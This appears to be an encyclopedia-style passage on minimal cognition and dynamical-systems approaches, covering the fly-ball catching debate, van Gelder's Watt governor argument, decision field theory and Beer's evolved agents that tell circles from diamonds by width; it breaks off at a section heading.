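# Minimal cognition, dynamical systems and the claim that cognition takes place in the brain

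## The claim that cognition takes place in the brain, and the terms of the dispute

Cognition covers perceiving, remembering, deciding, solving problems and using language. Many cognitive scientists hold that all of it takes place in the brain, with the eyes and ears delivering inputs and the muscles carrying out the results. Newen and Gallagher (2026), in *4E Cognition*, call this brain-bound view "neurocentric". Since the 1990s the philosopher Tim van Gelder, the cognitive scientist Randall Beer and theorists who call their approach "enactive" have argued that cognition arises instead from the joint activity of brain, body and surroundings. Beer has tried out the idea on simulated agents simple enough to analyse completely. The phrase "minimal cognition" comes from this work. It refers to the simplest form of cognition, and also to the question of which systems have it.

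The brain-bound view is usually combined with the computational hypothesis, which says that cognitive agents are digital computers in the sense that they manipulate representations by an algorithm. A representation is an internal state that stands for something and that the system uses because it stands for that thing. Dove (2021), in *Embodied Cognition*, describes the usual sequence, in which the nervous system converts the energy of a stimulus into a symbolic expression, rules transform the expression step by step, and the result is a grammatical sentence, a solution to a logic problem or a perception of a room in depth. Psychologists who work this way design experiments to find out what the internal states represent and which steps the algorithm follows.

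Computationalists have a serious argument for placing so much of cognition in the brain. Any pattern of light on the retina could have come from infinitely many arrangements of surfaces, so the light alone does not determine which arrangement is present. Yet people immediately see a definite world. Computationalists conclude that the brain supplies the missing information using background knowledge and unconscious inference, much as a walker infers from footprints in snow that a deer has passed.

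The claim that cognition takes place in the brain and the claim that cognition is computation do not imply each other. Someone can believe that cognition stays in the brain but deny that the brain is a digital computer, or believe that cognition is computation and that some of the computing runs through notebooks and fingers. So evidence against symbols in the head is not by itself evidence that cognition extends outside the head.

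The critique has several sources. One is cybernetics, the mid-century study of control and feedback in animals and machines. *Exploring the landscapes of "computing"* (2020) traces a line of work from Ross Ashby's 1952 model of the brain to Beer, and *Hybrid Life* (2022) traces Beer's 1995 mathematics of interacting brain, body and environment to the same cybernetic arguments. James Gibson, in his ecological psychology of the 1960s and 1970s, replied to the argument from ambiguous light that perceivers move, and that movement produces regularities a frozen retinal image lacks. The edges of a square shift differently from those of a diamond as a person walks past, so the person can tell the two apart without inferring anything. Around 1990 the roboticist Rodney Brooks built robots that had no internal map and whose sensors were wired straight to behaviours such as avoiding and wandering. His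 advice was to "use the world as its own model". The enactive approach dates from *The Embodied Mind* (1991), by Francisco Varela, Evan Thompson and Eleanor Rosch.

### Catching a fly ball

A batter hits a high ball. An outfielder some 250 feet away starts running and, a few seconds later, catches it. How?

On the computational account, the fielder solves a physics problem in the head and then acts on the answer. Saxberg proposed in 1987 that fielders perceive the ball's initial direction, speed and angle, use these in an internal simulation of projectile motion to predict where the ball will land, and then run there.

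The critics' favourite alternative goes back to a short physics paper by Chapman in 1968, and it needs no landing point. Let γ be the angle of the ball above the fielder's eye level. Suppose the fielder happens to be standing exactly where the ball will come down after a flight of T seconds. At time t the ball's height is ½gt(T − t), where g is the acceleration due to gravity, and its horizontal distance from the fielder is v(T − t), where v is its horizontal speed. Divide one by the other and the T − t cancels:

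$$\tan\gamma = \frac{g\,t}{2v}$$

For a fielder in the right place, the tangent of the ball's angle of elevation climbs at a steady rate. If the climb speeds up, the fielder is too close in and the ball will sail overhead. If it slows down, the ball will drop in front. *Plant Bioinspired Ecological Robotics* gives the rule in this form. The fielder only has to keep running back when the image accelerates and forward when it decelerates, without ever working out where the ball will land. Balls hit to one side need a further rule, such as running so that the ball seems to trace a straight line.

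Wilson and Golonka (2013), in *Embodied Cognition is Not What you Think it is*, think the curved paths fielders run show that they don't compute where the ball will land, since they would then run straight there. An experiment at Brown University seemed to support this view. Fink, Foo and Warren had twelve experienced players chase simulated fly balls in virtual reality, and concluded that vision guides the run "without requiring an internal model of the ball's trajectory" (quoted in Los Angeles Times, 2010). Brown University (2010) announced that prediction has little to do with catching.

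That conclusion now looks premature. *The predictive outfielder* (Aguado and López-Moliner, 2025) presents a model that does predict. It continually re-estimates the landing place and the remaining flight time from what the runner sees, treating gravity and the size of the ball as known constants, and its simulated runner also follows curved paths. Under normal gravity these paths are almost indistinguishable from those of the running rule, so the Brown experiment could not have told the two apart. Aguado and López-Moliner therefore raised and lowered gravity by ten per cent in virtual reality. The paths of the eleven people whose data they analysed shifted in a pattern that the predictive model reproduced and the running rule did not, even after they gave the rule extra adjustable parameters. The best fit combined roughly one part of Earth's gravity with four parts of the simulated gravity,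 so the runners may have still relied a little on their experience of normal gravity.

The study is small, and the balls landed only three metres from where people started, a much shorter run than an outfielder often makes. Still, we can no longer infer from curved paths that runners make no prediction. The result also doesn't establish that they simulate the ball's flight in their heads. Aguado and López-Moliner lean towards the view that optical variables could cue the strength of gravity without any internally represented assumption about it. Computational theorists treat the running rules as something to explain. *Computational elements of natural vision* raises the questions of why people use these particular rules and how they switch between them, and points to a model of catching as optimal feedback control, in which a runner keeps choosing the best next movement given noisy observations.

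A believer in the brain-bound view can fully accept Chapman's rule. On this view, the eye registers the ball, the brain extracts the optical acceleration and sends a command, and the legs move accordingly. This takes less computation than simulating a parabola, but the computation still happens in the brain.

### Three claims that are easy to confuse

Critics of the brain-bound view tend to run together three things:

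1. The body and the world causally affect cognition.
2. Nobody can explain behaviour by studying the brain alone.
3. The body and the world are parts of the cognitive process.

Call them the causal claim, the explanatory claim and the constitution claim.

Nobody denies that the body and the environment causally affect cognition. Every step a fielder takes changes what reaches the eye, and Newen and Gallagher point out that there would be no mental activity without oxygen in the air.

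The explanatory claim is stronger, and some psychologists resist it in practice because their method is to look for the content of inner states. But someone who holds that cognition takes place in the brain can accept it. A complete recording of the fielder's neurons would not explain the curve of the run to someone who did not know where the ball was. Beer (2003) states the general version in *The Dynamics of Active Categorical Perception*: an agent's behaviour arises from ongoing interaction between its brain, its body and its environment. Behaviour involves the body by definition, but cognition may not, so the explanatory claim leaves open where cognition takes place.

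The real disagreement is over constitution. A constituent of something is part of it, rather than a cause that acts on it from outside. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Embodied Cognition*, in the version before Dove revised it, illustrates the difference with a scone. Baking powder and a hot oven both make a scone rise, but only the baking powder is part of it. Newen and Gallagher use a car. The motor is constitutive of the car, while the fuel only matters to its running, because a car with an empty tank is still a car. They also give the strict philosophical test, by which a feature is constitutive of a process if the process could not exist without it in any possible situation. This is a demanding test for an external object such as a baseball.

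The critics also disagree with each other on this point. *Embedded* cognition holds that the environment only influences cognition causally, while extended and enactive theorists, as *What Is Embodied Cognition (EC)?* notes, often say that in some circumstances the environment is a constituent of cognition. Embedded theorists can therefore accept the brain-bound view of where cognition takes place, even if they disagree with its usual methods.

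Wilson and Golonka's argument shows how easily the claim that the body helps cause cognition can be confused with the claim that the body is part of cognition. They observe that bodies moving through the world do much of the work of reaching our goals, and they hold that a radical change in what we take cognition to be follows inevitably. That inference needs a further premise. Someone who holds that cognition takes place in the brain can agree that the body does much of the work of catching a ball, and say that this is why the brain has so little thinking left to do. Philosophers have long disputed whether any argument can get from the first claim to the second. Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa have called the step a fallacy since 2001.

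### A neuron that stays switched

Critics who want to describe exactly how brain, body and world interact generally use the mathematics of dynamical systems. A dynamical system is a set of possible states, a set of times, and a rule for how the state changes over time. One model neuron is enough to illustrate the main ideas.

The neuron comes from a family that Beer (2021), in *The Global Structure of Codimension-2 Local Bifurcations in Continuous-Time Recurrent Neural Networks*, analyses in general form. In these networks the states of the model neurons change continuously and feed back on one another. The smallest has a single neuron, which feeds back on itself:

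$$\frac{ds}{dt} = -s + 6\,\sigma(s-3) + I, \qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Here s is the neuron's state, roughly how excited it is, and I is external input. The logistic function σ rises smoothly from 0 to 1 and gives the neuron's output. The term −s makes excitation decay, and the middle term feeds the neuron's own output back to it, multiplied by six. Beer notes that people most commonly read such an equation as a model of a nerve cell's average firing rate.

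The *state space* is the set of all the states the system could be in. For one neuron it is a line, for two it is a plane, and so on. When I is 0, the neuron's state stays constant (ds/dt = 0) at three points, s ≈ 0.42, s = 3 and s ≈ 5.58. At s = 2 the rate of change is about −0.39, so the state falls towards 0.42. At s = 4 it is about +0.39, so the state rises towards 5.58. The two outer points are *attractors*, states towards which the system moves from nearby states. The point at 3 is unstable, so a small disturbance sends the state away from it, towards 0.42 if the state drops below 3 and towards 5.58 if it rises above 3.

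A positive input I raises the rate of change by the same amount everywhere, which moves the lower attractor up the line and the watershed down until they meet at I ≈ 0.415. (The rate of change and its slope are both zero there. Zero slope means 6σ(1 − σ) = 1, which gives s ≈ 1.68, and the zero rate of change then gives I ≈ 0.415.) Past that value both disappear, leaving only the high attractor. A *bifurcation* is a qualitative change like this in a system's attractors when a parameter passes a critical value. This kind, in which two resting points merge, is a saddle-node bifurcation.

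Suppose the neuron's state is 0.42 when an input of I = 1 arrives, and the state starts to climb. If the input lasts longer than about 3.6 time units (one unit is the time constant of the neuron's leak), the state passes 3, and after the input stops it continues to 5.58 and stays there. If the input stops sooner, the state falls back. A weak input of 0.3 never switches the neuron up, however long it lasts. A sufficiently long input below −0.415 switches it down again.

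Two of these neurons can have identical connections and receive no input, yet one sits at 0.42 and the other at 5.58, only because the second got a push an hour ago. This can be read as memory without a stored symbol, since no record is written or looked up and the past survives only in which attractor the system occupies. It can also be read as a one-bit store, since the circuits that hold a 0 or a 1 in an ordinary computer also work by having two stable states. *Dynamical Systems Approaches to Cognition* (Schöner 2022) is close to the second reading. It works with fields of model neurons in which a peak of activation can outlast the input that raised it, treats these peaks as the units of representation, and uses their persistence to account for working memory. The arithmetic is the same on both readings. To choose between them, we would need to know whether another part of the system uses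 the high state *because* it stands for the earlier push, but this test can't be applied to a lone neuron, which has no other parts.

So far I has been a number that an experimenter sets. Let the world set it instead. Say the neuron steers a small animal near a lamp, and I is the light it receives, measured above or below some middle level. When s is above 3 the animal backs away and the light slowly fades. When s is below 3 it creeps closer and the light slowly grows:

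$$\frac{dI}{dt} = k\,(3 - s), \qquad k \text{ small and positive}$$

Two systems are *coupled* when the state of each affects how the other changes, as is now the case for the neuron and the light. If the neuron starts low, the animal approaches, and when the light grows past 0.415 the lower attractor vanishes and the neuron shoots up. The animal then retreats, but the neuron stays high until the light drops below −0.415, when the upper attractor vanishes and the cycle starts again. The animal shuttles back and forth indefinitely. On its own, the neuron always settles down when its input is constant, and the light only brightens or fades when s is fixed. The rhythm is therefore a property of the coupled pair, which is a small example of the explanatory claim.

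The lamp example is not an instance of the constitution claim, because nothing in the two equations makes the lamp part of the animal's cognition. A second nerve cell that obeyed the lamp's equation would produce the same rhythm with the entire loop inside the skull. Schöner allows for loops that close within the nervous system, and an earlier chapter (Schöner 2007) takes for granted that cognitive processes are "within the organism's nervous system". Schöner is thus a committed dynamicist who takes the brain-bound side on where cognition happens.

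## Van Gelder's dynamical hypothesis

Tim van Gelder drew a more ambitious conclusion from the mathematics that Schöner applies inside the nervous system. In 1995 he used the example of a steam engine to answer an argument that had supported the computational hypothesis for decades, that nobody had proposed an alternative. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who gave the hypothesis its best-known form in 1976, listed the absence of specific competitors among their reasons for believing it.

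### The governor

A steam engine that drives machinery has to run at a nearly constant speed, even though the boiler pressure and the workload vary. The throttle valve controls the speed by changing how much steam reaches the pistons. The problem is to design a device that adjusts the valve without an attendant.

Wheeler (1993), in *Explaining the Behaviour of Springs, Pendulums, and Cognizers*, reviewed van Gelder's argument before its 1995 publication and sets out the procedure that a computational engineer might write:

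1. Measure the speed of the flywheel.
2. Compare it with the desired speed.
3. If they differ, measure the steam pressure, calculate how much it should change, calculate the valve adjustment that would bring this about, and make the adjustment.
4. Go back to step 1.

A machine that follows this procedure needs a speedometer, a pressure gauge, devices to do the calculations, something to turn the valve, and an executive that keeps the steps in order. The parts work together by passing one another values that stand for speed or pressure.

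James Watt's governor, from the late eighteenth century, has none of this. A vertical spindle turns with the flywheel. Two hinged arms hang from the spindle, each with a metal ball at its end. When the engine speeds up, the balls swing outwards and upwards, and a linkage from the arms closes the valve. When the engine slows, the arms drop and the valve opens. (The speed stays near a set value, though not exactly at it, since a heavier load needs a wider valve, so lower arms, so a slightly slower engine.)

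Let θ be the angle between the arms and the vertical, and ω the speed of the engine. Newton's laws give

$$\frac{d^2\theta}{dt^2} = (n\omega)^2\sin\theta\cos\theta - \frac{g}{l}\sin\theta - r\,\frac{d\theta}{dt}$$

The first term is the centrifugal effect on the balls, where n is the gear ratio between engine and spindle. The second is gravity pulling the arms down, where l is their length, and the third is friction at the hinges. At a constant engine speed, the arms come to rest where the first two terms balance, at cos θ = g/(l(nω)²). Arms 40 centimetres long settle at about 52° when the spindle turns 60 times a minute, and at about 59° when it turns 66 times. Below about 47 turns a minute they hang straight down. The speed at which they first lift is a bifurcation, like the point at which the model neuron's attractor vanishes.

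But the engine doesn't hold one speed, because the arms are working its valve:

$$\frac{d\omega}{dt} = F(\omega,\ \tau(\theta),\ \dots)$$

Here τ is the valve setting, which depends on the arm angle, and the dots stand for quantities such as steam pressure and load. Engine speed is a state variable of the engine and a parameter in the governor's equation, while the arm angle is a state variable of the governor and sets a parameter of the engine. So the engine and governor are coupled in the same sense as the neuron and the lamp.

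Neither the governor nor the engine can be studied alone to find out whether the engine's speed will settle. Suppose the engine has no tendency of its own to settle, and consider small departures from steady running. Let r measure the friction in the hinges of the governor's arms, A how strongly the arms return to their resting angle, B how strongly extra speed lifts them, and C how sharply the engine slows for each degree that the arms are too high. A standard stability test shows that the speed settles only if rA > BC. With frictionless hinges (r = 0), the speed swings more and more widely. The friction is a property of the governor, while C depends on the engine and its valve.

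### Why van Gelder denies that it computes

Van Gelder defines computation as the manipulation of representations in ways that respect what they stand for. He agrees that Watt's device implements a function from engine speeds to valve settings, and that someone could call this analog computation, though not in the sense that matters to cognitive science. His case therefore depends on whether the device contains representations, and he holds that it "makes no use of representation at all".

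The arm angle is the obvious candidate for a representation of the engine's speed, since it rises and falls with that speed. Van Gelder rejects it for two reasons. First, the angle and the speed match reliably only in equilibrium. If a load comes off and the spindle jumps from 60 to 66 turns a minute, the arms are still near 52° at that moment, the angle for the old speed. Yet the governor is needed at just such moments. Second, the arm angle is a cause of the engine's speed as well as an effect of it, so it is wrong to describe the relation as a one-way one in which the angle registers the speed. Van Gelder concludes that representation is too simple a concept for this relationship and that the right one is coupling. Other philosophers have contested this conclusion.

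Van Gelder lists four more differences between the devices. The computational governor has specialised sub-units that communicate, it cycles through measuring, computing and acting, its timing is of a different kind, and it is naturally described by an algorithm, whereas Watt's device is naturally described by a differential equation. Wheeler points out that most of these add little once the representations are gone. Without representations, there are no messages for sub-units to pass and nothing to compute with. The difference in description also presupposes what van Gelder is trying to establish.

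Timing is the exception. The algorithm's steps must come in the right order and quickly enough, but the algorithm doesn't fix how long each one takes. Watt's device has no steps, and the acceleration of its arms at each instant depends on what the engine is doing at that instant.

Computationalists can object that van Gelder has set up a straw man, since nobody would build such a fussy computational governor. Wheeler's answer, which seems right to me as far as it goes, is that a leaner version would still measure, represent and calculate, or else it would not be a computational governor.

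Van Gelder compares people to governors because both deal continuously with surroundings that change while they act, partly as a result of their actions. If the governor is best understood through coupling rather than computation, the same may be true of people. He proposes Watt's governor as a better archetype for models of cognition than the Turing machine, the idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape one square at a time.

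### The 1998 statement

The slogan of the dynamical hypothesis is that cognitive agents are dynamical systems. On the usual broad definition, digital computers are dynamical systems too, since they change state by a rule, so the slogan is compatible with cognitive agents being digital computers. Van Gelder (1992), in *The Proper Treatment of Cognition*, accepted this, following Marco Giunti in treating computational systems as special cases of dynamical ones. He held that the real contrast was between kinds of dynamical system. By 1998 he wanted a sharper opposition, so he defined both dynamical systems and digital computers more narrowly.

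A digital computer, on his 1998 account, meets four requirements:

- **Digital variables.** Each variable takes one of a set of discrete values, and takes it unambiguously.
- **Discrete time.** The system's times are a sequence of separate moments.
- **An algorithm.** A finite recipe fixes every change of state, and the changes happen because the states have the digital properties that the recipe mentions.
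- **An interpretation.** The states correspond systematically to some subject matter, such as numbers, and the system's behaviour makes sense in the light of that correspondence.

A dynamical system, in the narrow sense, is a quantitative system, and a system can be quantitative at several levels. It is quantitative in state when there are distances between its states and its behaviour depends systematically on those distances. It is also quantitative in time when the amount of change depends on how much time passes, so that it has a rate of change. The model neuron of the previous section is quantitative in both ways. At the deepest level, how fast a system changes depends on how fast it is already changing, as in Watt's governor, where the friction on the arms depends on their current speed.

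None of this is true of a Turing machine. If a square on its tape contains an A, it makes no difference whether A is "closer" to B than to Z, because only the symbol's identity matters. The machine's time steps are ordered, but van Gelder remarks that names from the New York telephone directory would label them as well as numbers do.

Mathematicians can define a distance on any set. Nick Chater and Ulrike Hahn suggested measuring the distance between two states of a computer by the number of steps between them, which would make every computer quantitative under van Gelder's definition. Van Gelder accepted that the definition needed repair and added the requirement that the distances be specifiable without first knowing how the system behaves.

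He split the slogan into two hypotheses. The *nature hypothesis* is about what agents are. For every kind of cognitive performance, the agent instantiates some quantitative system whose behaviour is that performance, at the highest level of causal organisation relevant to explaining it. Specifying the level keeps the hypothesis from being trivial. The electrical currents in a pocket calculator form a dynamical system, but at the level that explains why it gives the right sum, the calculator is a digital computer. Van Gelder claims that people, by contrast, are dynamical systems at the level that explains their cognitive performances. An agent may also be many dynamical systems at once, such as one for making decisions and another for coordinating its fingers. The hypothesis covers only natural agents, such as people and other animals, and leaves open whether a digital computer could think.

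The *knowledge hypothesis* is the methodological claim that cognitive scientists can and should understand cognition by building dynamical models and analysing them with dynamical concepts. A computationalist asks what a mental state is made of and which state comes next. A dynamicist asks where the state lies relative to others, which attractors are nearby, and when the system gets there. Computationalists think of a process as starting with an input and halting with an output, whereas dynamicists think of it as already running when an input changes its course.

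### Decision field theory

Van Gelder needed a dynamical account of something that, unlike catching balls or governing engines, everybody would call thinking. One of his main examples was the decision field theory of Jerome Busemeyer and James Townsend (1993).

On the usual account, a person choosing between gambles multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability, adds the products for each gamble, and picks the gamble with the larger total. In decision field theory, the person's attention shifts among the outcomes. At each moment, the outcomes they are attending to give every option a value, its *valence*. A preference state for each option accumulates these valences over time, and the person acts when a preference crosses a threshold.

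In a simplified version, someone can have four dollars for certain, or toss a coin for ten dollars or nothing. When she thinks of heads, the gamble looks six dollars better than the sure thing. When she thinks of tails, it looks four dollars worse. Suppose heads and tails come to mind at random, equally often, and her preference starts at zero and rises by six or falls by four with each thought. If she acts as soon as it reaches 4 or −4, she decides on her first thought and gambles half the time. With a threshold of 10, she takes about five thoughts on average and gambles 71 per cent of the time. With a threshold of 20, she takes about fifteen thoughts and gambles 84 per cent of the time.

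Comparing averages gives only one answer, to gamble, because the coin toss is worth five dollars on average. Modeling preference as it accumulates predicts how likely each choice is, how long it takes, and how time pressure changes it. Busemeyer and Townsend claimed that their full model predicts real decisions better than any model that leaves out time and chance. Port (2000), in *Dynamical Systems Hypothesis in Cognitive Science*, adds that it accounts for vacillation and for why some decisions take longer than others.

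The toy version changes in discrete steps that anyone can work out with pencil and paper, but this doesn't make the decision-maker a digital computer on van Gelder's definition. Her preference has a size, and what she does depends on how far it is from the threshold. A digital computer can simulate her, but it can also simulate the solar system, which isn't a digital computer.

### Where the system ends

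Watt's governor fits poorly with the brain-bound picture of inputs, inner processing and outputs, because there is no moment when its input has arrived but its output has not yet begun. In 1995, van Gelder extended this point to cognition. He argued that the nervous system, body and environment all change continuously and influence one another at the same time, so the true cognitive system is a single system that includes all three.

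Van Gelder argued more carefully in 1998. When two systems are coupled, we can treat them as two systems, each supplying parameters to the other, or as one larger system. We choose which variables to study, and the world then determines whether they depend on one another and how they behave. A useful set can include variables outside the body. Ecological psychologists describe visually guided walking as change in a system that includes the pattern of light flowing past the eye, and decision field theory includes the agent's position as a variable.

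This supports the explanatory claim, and the governor's stability condition is a clear example. It supports the constitution claim less well. If the choice of boundary is partly ours, a neuroscientist may draw it at the skull and treat everything else as parameters. To show that the larger system is the *cognitive* one, van Gelder would need an account of what makes a process cognitive, and in 1998 he expressly declined to offer one. His own definitions are also in tension with the wider boundary. He writes that an object instantiates a system when all of the system's variables are features of that object, but also that the system behind an agent's performance may include variables outside the agent. These statements are consistent only if an animal's relations to its surroundings, such as its position, count as features of the animal.

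Van Gelder also argues for the wide view on the grounds that brain, body and environment are all best described dynamically, so a dynamical account of cognition will be easier to connect to them than a computational one. Port emphasizes the same advantage. But it is an advantage for the theorist, since digital devices can also be coupled to the systems they control. Many modern engines have electronic governors that sample the speed, calculate a correction and adjust the fuel.

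### From governors to minds

Those electronic governors also limit what anyone can conclude from Watt's. Both kinds do the same job, so you have to look inside a governor to find out which kind it is, and the same is true of brains. But Watt's governor does show that a task for which an engineer can easily write an algorithm may have a solution that involves no algorithm. That is enough to rebut the argument that cognition must be computation because there is no alternative.

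Van Gelder uses Watt's governor as an example of a system without representations, but it is not much evidence that human cognition lacks computation. The speed that the governor regulates is always physically present and acts on its arms. Much of what people think about is absent, such as next week's meeting, a dead relative, or the ten dollars that a coin toss may or may not bring. Van Gelder himself counts coordination with remote states of affairs among the signs of cognition. Decision field theory, his example of higher cognition, deals with absent outcomes, but it uses variables that represent how attractive the options are. So neither example shows higher cognition without representations. Van Gelder could accept this, since in 1998 he said that most dynamical models contain representations and that the hypothesis opposes only digital computation.

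Dynamicists have had some success in explaining behaviour that seemed to depend on concepts. Babies of about ten months who repeatedly find a toy under one cover, then watch an adult hide it under another, often reach for the first cover again. Jean Piaget took this to show that babies lack a proper concept of an object. Port describes a dynamical model by Esther Thelen, Schöner and colleagues in which the earlier reaches leave a bias towards reaching the same way. The model predicts fewer errors after a single earlier reach, or when the second toy is more interesting than the first, and Port reports that babies behave accordingly. Port concludes that the representation of the object has nothing to do with the mistake. That's too strong, since a baby with a poor understanding of hidden objects would presumably also be influenced by habit, but Piaget's explanation is no longer the only one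 available.

Mental arithmetic is at the other end of the scale. Van Gelder says it is an exception to the hypothesis if it literally consists of manipulating symbols in the head, but he warns against assuming that it does just because it feels that way. People can imagine the Eiffel Tower without having a picture of it in their heads. Port is willing to count arithmetic and perhaps sentence production as serial and symbolic, but insists that somebody must then explain how a continuously changing brain produces discrete symbols.

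Van Gelder called the hypothesis an open empirical one and did not claim to have proved it. His reasons for pursuing it were the record of dynamics in the rest of science, the fact that cognition happens in real time and is embedded in a body and a world, and the need to explain how so much order arises in brains that nobody designed. Nick Braisby, Richard Cooper and Bradley Franks doubted that it was empirical, objecting that nobody could test it without a way to identify the "highest relevant level". Van Gelder compared it to the claim that natural selection produced all biological complexity, which also yields no specific prediction by itself. He said the dynamical hypothesis will have proved false if, after long investigation, cognitive scientists abandon dynamical models for something else.

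That is a fair account of how scientists drop a framework, but it sets no date and is little help to a researcher deciding what to believe now. Beer, who sided with van Gelder, thought the knowledge hypothesis was really a bet on which theoretical framework would prove fruitful. He expected more from careful study of concrete examples than from debate over definitions, and recommended designing and analysing idealised model agents.

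## Beer's simulated agents and how one tells circles from diamonds

Beer recommended simulated agents because nobody can yet do the equivalent work on a real animal. To explain how an animal's behaviour arises from its brain, body and surroundings together, a researcher would have to record and manipulate a large part of its nervous system while also controlling the relevant features of its body and environment. In *The Dynamics of Active Categorical Perception in an Evolved Model Agent*, Beer argues that even with all those data, we would still lack the concepts and mathematics to understand such a complete system. Meanwhile, people were arguing about embodiment and dynamics mostly from rival intuitions.

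Beer's precedent was Galileo's frictionless plane. No such plane exists, but thinking about one shows that a force changes an object's velocity rather than maintaining it, and physicists can then add friction back as another force. Beer wanted "frictionless brains" in similarly idealized bodies and environments. He hoped they would show what a dynamical explanation of a whole agent looks like and give both sides something definite to argue about, but he didn't expect them to make quantitative predictions that anyone could test on an animal.

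The agents also had to do something that cognitive scientists would care about. "Minimally cognitive behaviour" is Beer's term for the simplest behaviour that raises questions of real cognitive interest, and someone can use it without believing that the agent has a mind. Beer acknowledges in *Evolution and Analysis of Minimally Cognitive Model Agents*, the abstract of a talk, that cognitive interest is partly a matter of taste. But it tends to go with how sophisticated the behaviour is and how loosely it depends on what the agent is sensing at that moment. The behaviour of Watt's governor is simple and depends closely on what it is sensing. In 1996 Beer evolved agents that turned towards objects, pointed at them and told them apart (Gallagher and Beer, *Evolution and Analysis of Dynamical Neural Networks for Agents*).

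In the 2003 study, Beer analyses in detail the best of the agents that told objects apart. Its task is a simple form of categorical perception, which means sorting continuously varying signals into discrete categories. The standard example is speech, where sounds can vary smoothly between one consonant and another, yet listeners hear one or the other. They also distinguish two sounds more easily when the sounds fall on opposite sides of the boundary. Beer called the exercise "mental calisthenics" and did not propose it as a serious model of how people perceive categories.

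### The agent and its task

The agent has a circular body of diameter 30 and can only move left or right. Objects fall towards it at a constant speed of 3, starting up to 50 units to either side. Some are circles of diameter 30 and others are diamonds (squares standing on a corner) with sides of 30. The agent has to be under the circles when they land and well away from the diamonds.

The agent's "eye" consists of seven rays spread over an angle of π/6, or 30°, so neighbouring rays are 5° apart. When a ray hits an object, the matching sensory neuron receives an input that grows as the object gets closer. This vision is very coarse, because at a height of 100, neighbouring rays near the edge are about nine units apart, whereas the diamond sticks out only about six units further than the circle on each side. In many positions, a circle and a diamond therefore touch the same rays and differ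 only in how far along each ray they are.

The seven sensory neurons connect to five interneurons, which also connect to one another and to themselves, and the interneurons connect to two motor neurons. Every neuron follows the same kind of equation as the single neuron that stays switched after a push:

$$\tau_i \frac{ds_i}{dt} = -s_i + \sum_{j} w_{ji}\,\sigma\big(g_j(s_j+\theta_j)\big) + I_i$$

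Here s is a neuron's state, and τ is its time constant, which sets how slowly it responds. The weight w_ji is the strength of the connection from neuron j to neuron i, and if it is negative, j inhibits i. The bias θ sets how easily a neuron becomes active, the gain g sets how sharply it does so, and I is the input from a ray, which only the sensory neurons receive. Networks of this type can approximate any smooth dynamical system if they have enough neurons, so choosing them commits Beer to little about how the agent will work.

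Two more equations describe the body and the world. Let x be the horizontal position of the object relative to the agent, and y its height:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = 5\,\big(\sigma(s_{13}+\theta_{13}) - \sigma(s_{14}+\theta_{14})\big), \qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = -3$$

The two motor neurons, numbered 13 and 14, drive the agent in opposite directions, and the difference between their outputs sets its speed, which can't exceed 5. The object's position relative to the agent determines what the rays detect. This changes the states of the neurons, which move the agent and so change the object's relative position. The network and its surroundings are therefore coupled, and sixteen equations describe the whole system, one for each neuron, one for x and one for y.

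Beer made the network symmetrical, so that every connection on the left has an equal counterpart on the right. This leaves 47 numbers to choose (36 connection strengths, five biases, five time constants and one gain). He did not choose them himself. He used an evolutionary algorithm, which starts with a population of random settings, scores each one, and keeps making random changes to the settings that score well. The score was the average over 24 trials:

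$$\frac{1}{24}\sum_{j=1}^{24} p_j, \qquad p_j = \begin{cases} 1-|d_j| & \text{for a circle}\\ |d_j| & \text{for a diamond}\end{cases}$$

where d is the horizontal distance between the centres of agent and object when the object arrives. (The distance has to be rescaled to run from 0 to 1 for the scores to come out as percentages.) The algorithm rewards an agent for where it ends up, and is indifferent to how it gets there. Beer saw this as the main attraction of the method, because a designer who built the network by hand would tend to build in a theory of how discrimination works.

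### What evolved

Fourteen runs, with different random starting points and slightly different set-ups, produced seven agents that scored above 90 per cent. After 80 generations, the best scored 99.83 per cent on the 24 trials. It scored 97.08 per cent on 10,000 new trials with random starting positions, so its performance generalised beyond the positions it evolved on. It was better at avoiding diamonds (about 99 per cent) than at catching circles (about 95 per cent).

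The agent does badly when an object starts very near the centreline, and it cannot avoid a diamond that starts exactly overhead, because each ray on the left then gives the same reading as its mirror image on the right. If the two halves of the network start in the same state, they stay in the same state, so the two motor neurons have equal outputs, dx/dt is zero, and the diamond lands on the agent. Any noise in the sensors would break the symmetry, but the equations contain none. The agent also misses circles that start in two wider bands of positions. These bands lie between the positions used during evolution, so mistakes there did not lower the agent's fitness.

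When an object appears, the agent centres it in its field of view, then sweeps back and forth underneath. The sweeps get smaller under a circle until the agent comes to rest, whereas under a diamond the agent eventually moves well away. Its movements look much the same for both shapes during the first half of the task. The difference becomes obvious at the second change of direction, when the agent moves back towards a circle but, with a diamond, only pauses and then keeps moving away.

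When Beer held objects still at a height of 175 or 200, the agent centred both shapes. Between 100 and 150 it kept scanning, faster for diamonds than for circles. At 75 it centred the circle and avoided the diamond, as it should. At 50 it did the reverse, but this doesn't matter in practice because by the time an object has fallen that far, the agent is normally either right underneath it or out of its way.

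### Width, not shape

To test for categorical perception, Beer made a series of hybrid objects. Describe the outline of each shape by its radius in every direction φ. A hybrid is a weighted average of the two outlines:

$$R_H(\varphi;\alpha) = (1-\alpha)\,R_C(\varphi) + \alpha\,R_D(\varphi)$$

The object is a circle at α = 0, a diamond at α = 1, and something like a circle growing corners in between. The agent had never encountered the intermediate shapes, but it sorted them roughly as listeners sort consonants. It caught nearly everything below about α = 0.3 and avoided most things above it, and its responses to two neighbouring hybrids differed most when the boundary lay between them. Oddly, catching peaked again at about α = 0.85, where the object is nearly a diamond.

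The circle fits exactly inside the diamond, so the two differ only by the diamond's four corners, and the agent can't see the top one. Beer tried all eight combinations of the other three. A corner on either side was enough to make the agent avoid the object, while the corner pointing down at it made almost no difference. This suggested that the agent responds to width. He then varied the width of ellipses, wedges, diamonds and a plain horizontal line. The agent treated them all nearly alike, with the boundary at a width of about 33 and the odd second peak at about 40. (A circle is 30 wide and a diamond 42.4.) The shape shifted the boundary slightly, so the agent is also slightly sensitive to how far an object protrudes towards it.

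So the agent tells narrow objects from wide ones, which in its world is enough to separate circles from diamonds. In *Anatomy of a Martian Iguana*, an MIT course paper, Fitzpatrick guessed this before Beer published his analysis. He had evolved his own agents from Beer's 1996 description, and all of them relied on width. One fled from a circle of diameter 42.4 and approached a diamond shrunk to a width of 30. He had only limited success when he gave circles and diamonds the same width to force the agents to use shape.

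This shows the value of analysing agents carefully. Someone who had only watched the agent score 97 per cent might easily have credited it with a concept of roundness.

### When the agent commits itself

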